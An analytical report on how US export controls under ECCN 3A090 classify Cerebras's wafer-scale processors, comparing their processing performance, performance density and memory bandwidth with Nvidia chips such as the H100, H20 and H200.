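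### How slow a wafer would have to be

The TPP test alone therefore puts the WSE-2, the WSE-3 and the WSE-3 Turbo in 3A090.a. Cerebras's first wafer, from 2019, probably belongs there too. According to The Next Platform, it had roughly half the performance of the WSE-2, which would give it a TPP of around 60,000.

To get below 4,800, a WSE-3 would have to stay under 0.3 petaflops, less than 2 per cent of its estimated dense speed. Cerebras could get there in either of these ways:

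- **Slow the clock.** With all 900,000 cores running, the clock would have to stay below 21 MHz (0.3 petaflops ÷ 900,000 cores ÷ 16 operations). Desktop computers had faster processors in the early 1990s.
- **Remove cores.** At the normal clock speed, the wafer could have at most about 17,000 working cores. Xie, Nanos and Kan describe the wafer as a grid of 84 identical dies, 12 by 7, so each has nearly 11,000 cores. Two working dies out of 84 would already be too many.

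A wafer this slow would still be on the control list. Entry 3A991.p covers other integrated circuits that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, but BIS controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is a much lighter restriction.

How 3A090 applies depends heavily on treating the wafer as one circuit rather than as 84 dies. Each die is about 550 square millimetres, smaller than a full reticle field, which is why there are 84 dies when only 54 full fields would fit in the same area. If each die were its own integrated circuit, a WSE-2 die would have a TPP of about 1,430, below every threshold in 3A090. A WSE-3 die would have about 2,980, and its status would depend on its performance density. The uncertainty about sparsity would then matter for the Turbo, because a die would have a TPP of about 5,950 if the wafer's dense speed is 31 petaflops, but only 4,760, just under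 the limit, if it is 25.

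## Performance density when the area is a whole wafer

Cerebras's wafers have a low performance density, about 2.6 for the WSE-2 and about 5.4 for the WSE-3, compared with 19.7 for Nvidia's H100. This doesn't affect how a whole wafer is classified, because a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more puts a chip in 3A090.a whatever its density. For smaller pieces of the same silicon, density can determine whether 3A090.a, the lighter 3A090.b or neither applies.

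### Why BIS divides by area

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not consider chip area in its first AI chip controls, in October 2022. It added performance density a year later to stop buyers from combining smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one.

Density helps because it doesn't change when a designer splits a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has TPP T and area A, and the designer replaces it with k smaller chips of the same design. Each has a TPP of T/k and an area of A/k, so its density is (T/k) ÷ (A/k) = T/A, the same as the original chip's.

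The H100 has a TPP of 16,000 on 814 square millimetres. If 4,800 TPP were the only threshold, Nvidia could get below it by splitting the design into four chips of 4,000 each. But those chips would still have a density of 19.7, well over 5.92, so they would stay in 3A090.a unless each had a TPP below 1,600. Because of the density test, Nvidia would therefore need eleven chips of about 74 square millimetres each, rather than four.

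Below 1,600, density doesn't matter, and a buyer can collect as many small, dense chips as they like. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume restricted parties can be stopped from aggregating weaker chips, but don't provide a way to stop them. That seems right below 1,600 but too strong above it, where the density test makes aggregation harder.

Lowering the 1,600 floor would bring in more chips that are not usually considered AI accelerators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that data-centre CPUs are already starting to cross the thresholds, largely because designers are making them better at AI. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appear to qualify for export to China under licence exception NAC.

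### Which silicon counts

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the applicable die area. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current is a raised fin or a suspended sheet instead of lying flat in the silicon surface, so the gate can control it from several sides. Cerebras's 7 nm and 5 nm wafers use non-planar transistors, so all 46,225 square millimetres of each wafer count.

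Under BIS's 2023 FAQs, memory on a logic die counts and high-bandwidth memory doesn't, so Cerebras's on-wafer memory lowers its density, while Nvidia's separate stacks have no effect. (Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) points out that these FAQs aren't binding, and advises companies that intend to rely on them to confirm the answers with BIS.)

A disabled core adds nothing to a chip's TPP but still counts toward its die area, so switching off cores lowers both TPP and density. Blank silicon presumably lowers density too. If Cerebras shipped the WSE-3 as an untrimmed disc of about 70,700 square millimetres, and BIS accepted the extra silicon as die area, the density would fall from 5.4 to 3.5 without any change to the processor.

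### The density of Cerebras's wafers

These are the densities for dense arithmetic, which is what BIS uses:

| | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | 120,000 | 46,225 | 2.6 |
| WSE-3 | 250,000 | 46,225 | 5.4 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 500,000 | 46,225 | 10.8 |
| H100 | 16,000 | 814 | 19.7 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 |

Cerebras's advertised speed for the WSE-3 is a sparse figure, and using it would give a performance density of 43. That can't be meaningfully compared with the H100's density, which is less than half as high but is based on dense speed.

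The WSE-3's performance density is uncertain because its speed on dense computation is uncertain. Estimates of its TPP range from 200,000 to 323,000, which gives densities from 4.3 to 7.0. The wafer reaches the 5.92 threshold at a TPP of about 273,700, which corresponds to a clock speed of 1.19 GHz. Most estimates fall slightly below that threshold.

Memory accounts for a lot of the gap between Cerebras and Nvidia. The WSE-3 has about 0.95 megabytes of memory per square millimetre, roughly 15 times as much as the H100. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so the WSE-3's 44 gigabytes take up about 2.1 trillion of the wafer's 4 trillion transistors, leaving less than half for arithmetic and everything else.

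Memory can't be the whole explanation for the wafer's lower density. Even if it filled half the wafer and BIS excluded that half from the area, the density would only double to 10.8, little more than half the H100's. Routing and control probably take up much of the remaining area. Each of the 900,000 cores has its own router and control logic, and does only 16 operations per cycle. A GPU shares its control logic among much larger blocks of arithmetic units. The H100 also runs faster, at up to about 1.8 GHz against perhaps 1.1 GHz for the wafer.

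### Why a low density does not free a wafer

A WSE-2's TPP is 25 times the level that puts a chip in 3A090.a regardless of performance density, so the WSE-2 would still be in 3A090.a if Cerebras filled half the wafer with blank silicon.

One paragraph of 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP of "1600 or more" and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92, with no upper limit on TPP. Oddly, a literal reading puts a WSE-3 with a density of 5.4 in 3A090.b as well as 3A090.a. This could matter because, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, data-centre chips in 3A090.b can qualify for License Exception NAC.

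The fuller rules for NAC close this gap. When BIS created the exception in 2023, it excluded anything that is designed or marketed for data centres and meets the 3A090.a parameters, and the WSE-3 meets both conditions. The overlap probably went unnoticed because hardly any ordinary chip could fall into it. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 needs more than 811 square millimetres of silicon to have a density under 5.92, and the reticle limits a single die to 858.

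### The chips that density leaves free

Density does leave some data-centre chips free that would be under control if they were smaller. To find them, turn the definition around. A chip's density is below some limit d when its area is greater than TPP ÷ d. Applying this to the thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b together gives the minimum area for a chip to be outside both:

| TPP | Density must be below | Silicon needed (mm²) |
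|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | no limit | any amount |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 | more than 500, rising to 750 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 | more than 1,500, rising to 3,000 |
| 4,800 or more | never free | – |

The silicon area a chip needs to remain uncontrolled doubles from 750 to 1,500 square millimetres at a TPP of 2,400. The reticle limit lies between these two areas. A designer can therefore make an uncontrolled chip with a TPP just under 2,400 as one large, ordinary die. An uncontrolled chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more must be either several dies in a package or a single piece of silicon stitched together from several exposures, like Cerebras's wafers.

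Current Cerebras silicon is too dense for that upper band, but the company's first wafer, from 2019, probably wasn't. Its TPP of around 60,000 gave it a density of about 1.3. A piece with six of the wafer's 84 dies would have had a TPP of roughly 4,300 on 3,300 square millimetres, putting it outside 3A090.

### Whether such chips are worth making

Nvidia has already made a chip on the lower side of the jump, the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as a version of Nvidia's Hopper design tailored for China, with about a sixth of the power of an H200, and says it used to be the upper limit on what Chinese firms could legally get. Nvidia lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. On a Hopper die of 814 square millimetres, that is a density of 2.9, just under 3.2.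 Nvidia reached these figures by using a large die and giving up most of its arithmetic performance.

Chips that pass the US rules still seem useful for serious work, at least when they have plenty of memory bandwidth. Customers bought the H20, one such chip, and *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent used it for its Hunyuan-Large model. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* therefore looks too pessimistic in judging that large transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, couldn't run efficiently on any hardware that passed the rules.

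The case for the larger chips, between 2,400 and 4,800, is much weaker. Here is roughly how much silicon it takes to match the TPP of one H100 with free chips:

- **Just under 1,600 each:** eleven small chips. At the H100's density, they need about 814 square millimetres in total.
- **Just under 2,400 each:** seven chips, with about 5,000 square millimetres.
- **Just under 4,800 each:** four chips, with about 10,000 square millimetres.

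So a designer who raises a chip's TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 gets twice the arithmetic for four times the silicon. Two H20-class chips would do the same arithmetic with half the silicon of the larger chip. Building the larger chip would make sense only if having everything on one piece of silicon, or in one package, were worth using twice the silicon.

Extra silicon might be useful if it were memory. Per unit of area, a 3,000 square millimetre piece could have as much memory as the WSE-3 but less than a third of its arithmetic performance. It would hold about 2.9 gigabytes, and its cores could read that memory at around 1.4 petabytes per second, some 450 times the rate at which an H100 reads its own. Neither TPP nor performance density limits memory bandwidth. But a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would need about 49 of these pieces, which would have to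 exchange data.

Academic work on compliant designs suggests that this direction is the promising one. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified the chip features that US rules limit (TPP, performance density and device bandwidth) and searched the designs still allowed. They measured performance on language-model inference, which has two stages: prefill, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and decoding, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, and decoding speed mostly on how fast it can read its memory.

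Their best compliant designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill and 27 per cent faster at decoding than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. Decoding probably improved more because it depends more on memory, which a cap on arithmetic does little to stop designers from improving.

Ning and Wentzlaff also found that chips with the same theoretical arithmetic performance can run at very different speeds, and that adding architectural constraints to the metric narrowed this spread by a factor of up to 42.4. They propose using such features in the rules, for instance to replace the question of whether a company *markets* a chip for data centres, or to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. This matters for wafers because performance density counts on-chip memory only as added area, when it may be the most valuable thing on the chip.

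A company building a large, low-density chip would also run into the presumption that chip factories and packaging firms face. One way to overcome it is a low transistor count, which BIS lets a factory estimate by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. The WSE-3 averages about 87 million per square millimetre. At that rate, a die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 350 square millimetres, but a chip above 1,600 TPP needs at least 500 to stay below the performance-density threshold. The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but a die would reach the 2029 limit at about 460 square millimetres.

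So the factory would need a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer. Cerebras could provide one, but it would be harder for a new company, particularly since the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule narrowed the options for designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

Finally, demand for chips of this kind has fallen. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for certain chips, such as the H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Neither limit concerns performance density, so a wafer's low density doesn't help it qualify. A Chinese buyer who can get a licensed H200 has little reason to want a licence-free chip with a quarter of its TPP.

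### Cutting a wafer into its dies

Each of the wafer's 84 dies measures about 17.9 by 30.7 millimetres, small enough to print in a single exposure. Suppose Cerebras cut the wafer into these dies and sold them separately.

The results of this thought experiment apply to real products because a company could design an ordinary chip with the same cores and area. Each entry in the table gives the TPP of a piece and the part of 3A090 that covers it if it's for data centres.

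| Dies left joined | Area (mm²) | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 1,430, none | 2,980, 3A090.b | 5,950, 3A090.a |
| 2 | 1,100 | 2,860, 3A090.b | 5,950, 3A090.a | 11,900, 3A090.a |
| 3 | 1,650 | 4,290, 3A090.b | 8,930, 3A090.a | 17,900, 3A090.a |
| 4 | 2,200 | 5,710, 3A090.a | 11,900, 3A090.a | 23,800, 3A090.a |
| 84 | 46,225 | 120,000, 3A090.a | 250,000, 3A090.a | 500,000, 3A090.a |

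Together, the 84 separate WSE-2 dies can do as much arithmetic as seven and a half H100s, and an exporter could ship them all without a licence under 3A090. The data-centre rule of November 2026 wouldn't change that, since it applies only to shipments of 3A090 and 4A090 chips and computers and their ".z" equivalents.

Even a die that filled the whole reticle field would not be controlled, because at a density of 2.6 its TPP would be about 2,230. This means 3A090 doesn't cover any single-exposure chip with the WSE-2's architecture and speed, but it does appear to cover the thirteen Xeons, which are general-purpose processors.

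The WSE-3 die is classified differently because it does about twice as much arithmetic in the same area. It falls under 3A090.b, so in the 2025 text it can qualify for NAC. For a sale to China, the exporter would have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. BIS warns in its FAQs that it may require one because of the type of chip, the quantity or the buyer.

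For this die, the uncertainty about the WSE-3's dense speed does affect the classification. At the lowest estimate, the die has a TPP of about 2,380 and a density of 4.3, which still puts it in 3A090.b. If The Register's guess of 1.4 GHz is right, its TPP is about 3,850 and its density is 7.0, which puts it in 3A090.a. Cerebras would know which classification is correct, but outsiders can't be sure.

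Density removes the same kind of uncertainty for the Turbo. At the lower estimate of its speed, a Turbo die has a TPP of 4,760, slightly too low for the TPP test, but its density of about 8.7 still puts it in 3A090.a. This is how BIS intended the density test to work.

The WSE-2's treatment is harder to call a failure of the rules. Its 84 dies, if separate, have the same total TPP as the wafer, but they aren't the same machine because they no longer share the wafer's internal wiring. If that wiring is very valuable, it's reasonable to control the wafer and not the separate dies. But neither BIS test measures the wiring, so the rules produce that result only because the wafer counts as one circuit.

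### Wafers made on an old process

Factories mostly stopped using planar transistors for leading-edge logic around the 16 and 14 nm generations, so the planar silicon excluded from the die area is made with older and cheaper processes.

Excluding planar chiplets from the area makes sense for packages that mix old and new dies. Suppose a designer has a 5 nm die with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres. Its density is 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. If planar chiplets counted, the designer could add 2,000 square millimetres of cheap, planar 28 nm logic to lower the density to 1.5, and the package would fall outside 3A090. Because BIS excludes them, the density stays at 6.7.

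The protection against padding is incomplete, because 14 nm FinFET silicon counts in full toward the area even though the process is more than a decade old. Adding such dies to a package would lower its calculated performance density, though BIS might object if the extra dies did nothing.

The clause gets strange when *all* the silicon is planar. The applicable die area is then zero, and density is TPP divided by zero. BIS doesn't address this case in the technical notes or in the FAQs, where it covers only planar chiplets in a mixed package. There are two ways to read it:

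- Density has no value, so the chip can't meet any density threshold. Only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies.
- Density is effectively infinite, so any planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is in 3A090.a.

The first reading makes more sense because an undefined performance density can't be "5.92 or more", and because BIS is generally less concerned about older processes. For example, its presumption about foundry-made chips covers only logic made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors.

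But the first reading has an awkward consequence, because an exporter adds up TPP over every processing unit on the circuit, planar or not, and divides it only by the non-planar area. A planar processor with a TPP of 2,000 falls outside 3A090.a on this reading. Adding a 50 square millimetre non-planar chiplet to its package to handle input and output would give a performance density of 40 and put the package in 3A090.a. A company in this position would do well to ask BIS, which said in the FAQs that it can respond to concrete examples.

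None of this would exempt a wafer-scale processor made on an old, planar process. A processor with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its performance density, and a wafer with the area of Cerebras's reaches that total with only 0.10 TPP per square millimetre, about a twelfth of what Cerebras achieved in 2019. A planar wafer built for AI would almost certainly exceed 0.10.

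## Bandwidth tests and the traffic that stays on the wafer

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a processor only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Cerebras's WSE-2, then the largest AI chip on sale, was 25 times over the arithmetic threshold but reached only half of the data-exchange threshold. It was therefore probably outside the control for about thirteen months, until BIS dropped the data-exchange test in November 2023. BIS has since used bandwidth in other ways, but none of them clearly counts the memory on a wafer.

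### The October 2022 test

In the original 3A090.a, the Bureau of Industry and Security set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- **Arithmetic:** 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP.
- **Transfer rate:** an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting traffic to and from volatile memory such as DRAM.

The second condition makes some sense for GPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of them, and they constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links is less suited to a cluster.

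The bandwidth test was also easy to design around. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia made versions of both chips with slower links for China, the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the originals, apart from the reduced bandwidth and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic.

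| Chip | TPP | Links, both directions (GB/s) | In 3A090 under the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 16,000 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 16,000 | 400 | No |
| WSE-2 | 120,000 | 300 | Apparently not |

The WSE-2's figure comes from the CS-2, which has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links. Together they carry 1.2 terabits, or 150 gigabytes, per second in each direction, which makes 300 GB/s both ways. (The 150 GB/s usually quoted for the WSE-3 also counts one direction, while Nvidia's 900 GB/s for the H100 counts both.)

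A WSE-2 outside 3A090 would have fallen under the much lighter control in 3A991.p. A Chinese buyer could still have needed a licence for a very large installation, because BIS also restricted items for supercomputers in China. A system can meet the BIS definition of a supercomputer by providing 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic in a limited space. A WSE-2 does at most about 1.9 petaflops at that precision, so reaching the threshold would have taken more than a hundred of them.

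### The wafer and the machine around it

The 300 GB/s figure is for the CS-2 system, but the 2022 test applied to the integrated circuit. The WSE-2 was outside 3A090 only if the wafer itself was below 600 GB/s, which is a little less certain.

As with arithmetic speed, BIS told exporters to use the manufacturer's highest claim for the circuit. That favours the WSE-2, since the bandwidth Cerebras advertised was that of the twelve Ethernet links. But the test also covered circuits that "are programmable to have" a rate of 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by turning off links that the customer could turn back on.

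The WSE-3 Turbo suggests that Cerebras's silicon may support more off-chip bandwidth than the system around it allows. The Turbo reportedly uses the same silicon as the WSE-3, but its off-chip links are twice as fast, at 300 GB/s. If that figure counts one direction, as the WSE-3's does, the Turbo reaches exactly 600 GB/s in total and would have met the 2022 test. It is unclear whether the WSE-2 had similar headroom.

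The exclusion for volatile memory doesn't change the result. A CS-2 receives model parameters from MemoryX, which contains a lot of DRAM, but they arrive through network equipment and servers, so that traffic probably counted. Leaving it out would only have lowered the total.

Most of a wafer's traffic stays inside one circuit and never reaches an input or output, so it does not count toward the bandwidth tests. *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) gives the bandwidth of the WSE-3's internal network as 214 petabits per second, or about 27 petabytes per second (PB/s). That is roughly 90,000 times what its Ethernet links can carry. If the same cores were spread over many chips, some of this traffic would have to cross between chips and would count.

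Treating the wafer as 84 separate circuits wouldn't have brought it under control either. Here is a rough calculation for the WSE-3:

1. Divided evenly among 900,000 cores, 214 petabits per second is about 30 GB/s per core, or a little over 7 GB/s for each of its four sides.
2. A die has about 10,700 cores, with roughly 400 along its edges.
3. So about 3,000 GB/s crosses the edges of a die in the middle of the wafer, if the wiring between dies is as dense as the wiring within them.

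That is five times the 2022 transfer threshold. But each WSE-3 die has a TPP of only about 2,980, and each WSE-2 die about 1,430, both below the 4,800 threshold. If the wafer's 84 dies are counted as one circuit instead, they have enough TPP but too little external bandwidth.

Neither Cerebras nor BIS seems to have said publicly how the WSE-2 was classified at the time. Cerebras had little reason to raise the matter because the 2022 control was aimed at China, where the company had done no business even before the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Boss Calls Nvidia ‘Un-American’ for Sanctions-Swerving GPUs*. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, complained that Nvidia "ran right up to the edge of the guidelines". The WSE-2 was apparently further from the transfer threshold than Nvidia's chips were, though not by design.

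### Why BIS dropped the test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" based on public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, the bureau gave a more specific reason, which was that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

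Slower links, like those on the A800 and H800, make a cluster less efficient, but the chips still do the same arithmetic, and engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data or exchange it while calculating. BIS therefore made TPP alone enough to restrict a chip and added the density test for smaller chips. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the result a "bright line restriction".

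In the 2023 rule, BIS responded to a commenter who had asked how to calculate the transfer rate, saying that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The revised entry has no such parameter, so the reply looks like a drafting mistake. A lower transfer-rate test, at 150 GB/s, apparently remained in 3A991.p, but the commenter had asked about 3A090.

The change took effect on 17 November 2023 and put the existing WSE-2 in 3A090.a. BIS also extended the controls beyond China and Macau to many other destinations, so the new classification mattered even to a company that didn't sell to China.

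### The H20 and bandwidth as a second trigger

In April 2025, the US again used bandwidth as a reason to control chips, this time slow ones. It targeted Nvidia's H20, which was below every threshold in 3A090 but had high memory bandwidth. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory running at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s).

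On 9 April, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other D:5 destinations, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025), the requirement also covers "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

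NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). By late July, according to Fortune (2025), the administration had signalled that it might allow sales. That would make licences easier to get, but exporters would still need them.

The 2022 test controlled a chip only if it had both high speed and high bandwidth, so a chip with low bandwidth was uncontrolled however fast it was. The H20 requirement makes high bandwidth a separate ground for control, so low bandwidth doesn't exempt a chip that 3A090 already covers. The wafer-scale WSE-3 stays in 3A090.a because of its TPP, whatever its bandwidth.

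The WSE-3 may also match the H20, depending on whether on-chip memory counts, which Nvidia doesn't specify in its summary of the requirement. The WSE-3's Ethernet links, at 300 GB/s both ways, are well short of the H20's 900 GB/s, but its on-chip memory runs at 21 PB/s, more than 5,000 times the H20's memory bandwidth.

The bandwidth test probably doesn't count traffic between a wafer's cores and its on-wafer SRAM. The H20's 4.0 TB/s figure covers its external memory and leaves out the SRAM in its on-die caches, so comparing it with another chip's internal memory would be inconsistent. If on-chip SRAM counted for both, the threshold would be much higher than 4.0 TB/s.

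### High-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c

BIS controls high-bandwidth memory directly in 3A090.c, using "memory bandwidth density", which is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* gives the threshold as more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

A WSE-3 would exceed that easily if the entry applied to it:

21,000,000 GB/s ÷ 46,225 mm² = 454 GB/s per mm², or about 227 times the threshold.

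3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. The WSE-3's SRAM is a different kind of memory and is part of the processor, so the entry doesn't apply to it.

This makes sense if the aim is to keep memory stacks from Chinese companies that design their own AI processors and need to put the stacks next to them. A company that builds a processor around SRAM doesn't need to import stacks, because the factory makes the memory along with the logic. 3A090.c doesn't obstruct such a design, and the controls on chip factories and their equipment matter more.

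### The January 2026 policy for China

To qualify for the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,800 by Tom's Hardware's calculation.

Meeting the two limits isn't enough. BIS limited the policy to products that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, and the exporter has to satisfy a long list of conditions, including these:

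- US customers must have enough supply, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for them.
- The total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau can't exceed half the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips can't be for military or weapons uses, and the buyer must screen remote users. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in, or with parent companies in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran.
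- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the deal.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from elsewhere, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to travel through the United States to qualify. Tom's Hardware argues that the conditions favour large suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD. Under the 50 per cent rule, for example, a start-up with few US sales can export very little.

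BIS defines DRAM bandwidth as the total bandwidth between the circuit and any DRAM chips, inside or outside the package. The exporter can leave out bandwidth to DRAM reached over an interconnect only if the reported "interconnect bandwidth" already includes it, so every connection to DRAM appears in one figure or the other.

That prevents exporters from hiding memory by moving it further from the processor, but it doesn't cover memory on the processor itself. This memory is SRAM, not DRAM, and reading it doesn't involve a second chip. The DRAM in MemoryX reaches a CS-3 over Ethernet, so it falls under interconnect bandwidth, which exporters have to report but BIS doesn't cap. The WSE-3's total DRAM bandwidth is therefore zero.

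| Measure | Level that matters | WSE-3 as the measure seems to work | WSE-3 if SRAM counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 transfer rate | 600 GB/s or more | 300 GB/s | 300 GB/s, since memory traffic was excluded |
| April 2025, H20's memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | none | 21,000,000 GB/s |
| April 2025, H20's interconnect | 900 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| 3A090.c | Above 2 GB/s per mm² | doesn't apply | 454 GB/s per mm² |
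| January 2026 DRAM bandwidth | Must be below 6,500 GB/s | none | 21,000,000 GB/s |

A WSE-3 still can't qualify for case-by-case review because its TPP is about twelve times the ceiling. Seven of its 84 dies, left joined, would fall under the ceiling, with a TPP of about 20,800, almost the same as the MI325X's. Their 3.7 gigabytes of SRAM would run at 1,750 TB/s, some 270 times the DRAM limit, but BIS would record their DRAM bandwidth as zero. The DRAM limit therefore places no restriction on this kind of chip. The seven-die piece would still fail on availability, because no such product was on sale in January 2026.

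### Does it matter that SRAM doesn't count?

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls the decoding stage of inference inherently memory-bound. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters again.

A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 16 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of them 250 times per second, which limits it to about 250 tokens per second for a single user, unless it uses techniques such as guessing several tokens at once. A WSE-3 can hold the whole model in SRAM and could in theory read it 1.3 million times per second. Other delays limit its speed long before it reaches that rate, so memory is no longer the main limit. This difference would presumably matter to a regulator worried about fast inference, but the DRAM bandwidth figure doesn't show it.

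Cerebras treats the two kinds of memory as comparable. Its May 2026 prospectus (Cerebras, 2026) lists the 21 PB/s as "memory bandwidth". Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) repeats the company's statement that its wafer has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia B200. If BIS had used the phrase "memory bandwidth" in January 2026 and told exporters to use the manufacturer's highest claim, as it did for transfer rates in 2022, SRAM might well have counted.

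The main reply is that TPP already covers the large SRAM chips, and it does cover every wafer Cerebras sells. A chip needs arithmetic units to make use of fast memory, so a designer who keeps adding both will eventually exceed the 4,800 threshold.

The TPP reply works for wafers but not for every chip built the same way. A reticle-sized die with the WSE-2's design would fall outside 3A090, yet its SRAM bandwidth, scaled down from the wafer's 20 PB/s, would be about 370 TB/s, more than 90 times that of the H20's memory.

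Capacity limits these smaller chips. The die would hold only 0.74 gigabytes, so a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters would need about 190 of them, compared with two H20s. The 190 dies would also have to pass data to each other over links much slower than their own memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* concludes that SRAM-only designs are insufficient, because language models soon outgrew the memory on chips from Cerebras and from Groq, which also filled its chips with SRAM.

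"Insufficient" seems too strong a word when judging whether such chips are worth controlling. They are expensive for the amount of memory they hold, but companies keep building them for customers who want speed. Nvidia unveiled an inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China without downgrading them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026). Such a sale would have been a good test of how BIS treats SRAM-based chips.

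Extending the existing limits to SRAM would be hard to do well, because nearly every processor has some. Suppose a server CPU has 96 cores, each able to read 128 bytes from its cache per cycle at 3.5 GHz. Its total cache bandwidth is 43 TB/s, more than ten times the H20's memory bandwidth, but an H20 would be the better choice for running a large model. Applying the limit only above a minimum SRAM capacity would exempt most CPUs, but AMD already sells some with over a gigabyte of cache, more than the reticle-sized die above. BIS would probably need to combine bandwidth, capacity and some measure of arithmetic, similar to the architectural limits that Ning and Wentzlaff propose.

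BIS's November 2026 rule doesn't appear to move in that direction. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes mentions no new bandwidth measure, and the threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies uses only TPP. Two data centres with the same TPP therefore count equally, even if one can generate text much faster because its processors keep the model in SRAM.

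## One wafer compared with the same computing power in separate chips

A wafer and a group of GPUs with the same total processing performance (TPP) are treated equally when BIS adds up TPP across a data centre or a country. A cap on the TPP of each chip can exclude the wafer but allow the GPUs, because all of the wafer's TPP counts as one chip's. Under the January 2026 policy for China, a supplier can get case-by-case review for sixteen Nvidia H200s but not for one WSE-3, although their total computing power is about the same.

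### A CS-3 and sixteen H100s

An H100 has a TPP of 16,000. A WSE-2 has the TPP of 7.5 H100s and a WSE-3 that of 15.6, though the WSE-3 figure could be anywhere from 12.5 to 20 because its dense speed is uncertain. A WSE-3 Turbo has the TPP of about 31 H100s.

Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, called the DGX H100, so one CS-3 is very close to two of those servers. The table uses the sizes, power figures and early-2025 prices that Kundu and colleagues list. The CS-3 price is an estimate. (A "U" is 1.75 inches of height in a rack.)

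| | One CS-3 | Two DGX H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 250,000 | 256,000 |
| Highest TPP of any one circuit | 250,000 | 16,000 |
| Processor silicon | 46,225 mm² | about 13,000 mm² |
| Rack space | 15U | 16U |
| Power | 23 kW | 20.8 kW |
| Price | about $2.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Memory on the processors | 44 GB | 0.8 GB |
| High-bandwidth memory | none | 1,280 GB |

For the same computing power, the two options take up about the same space and use about the same amount of electricity, but the CS-3 costs over three times as much.

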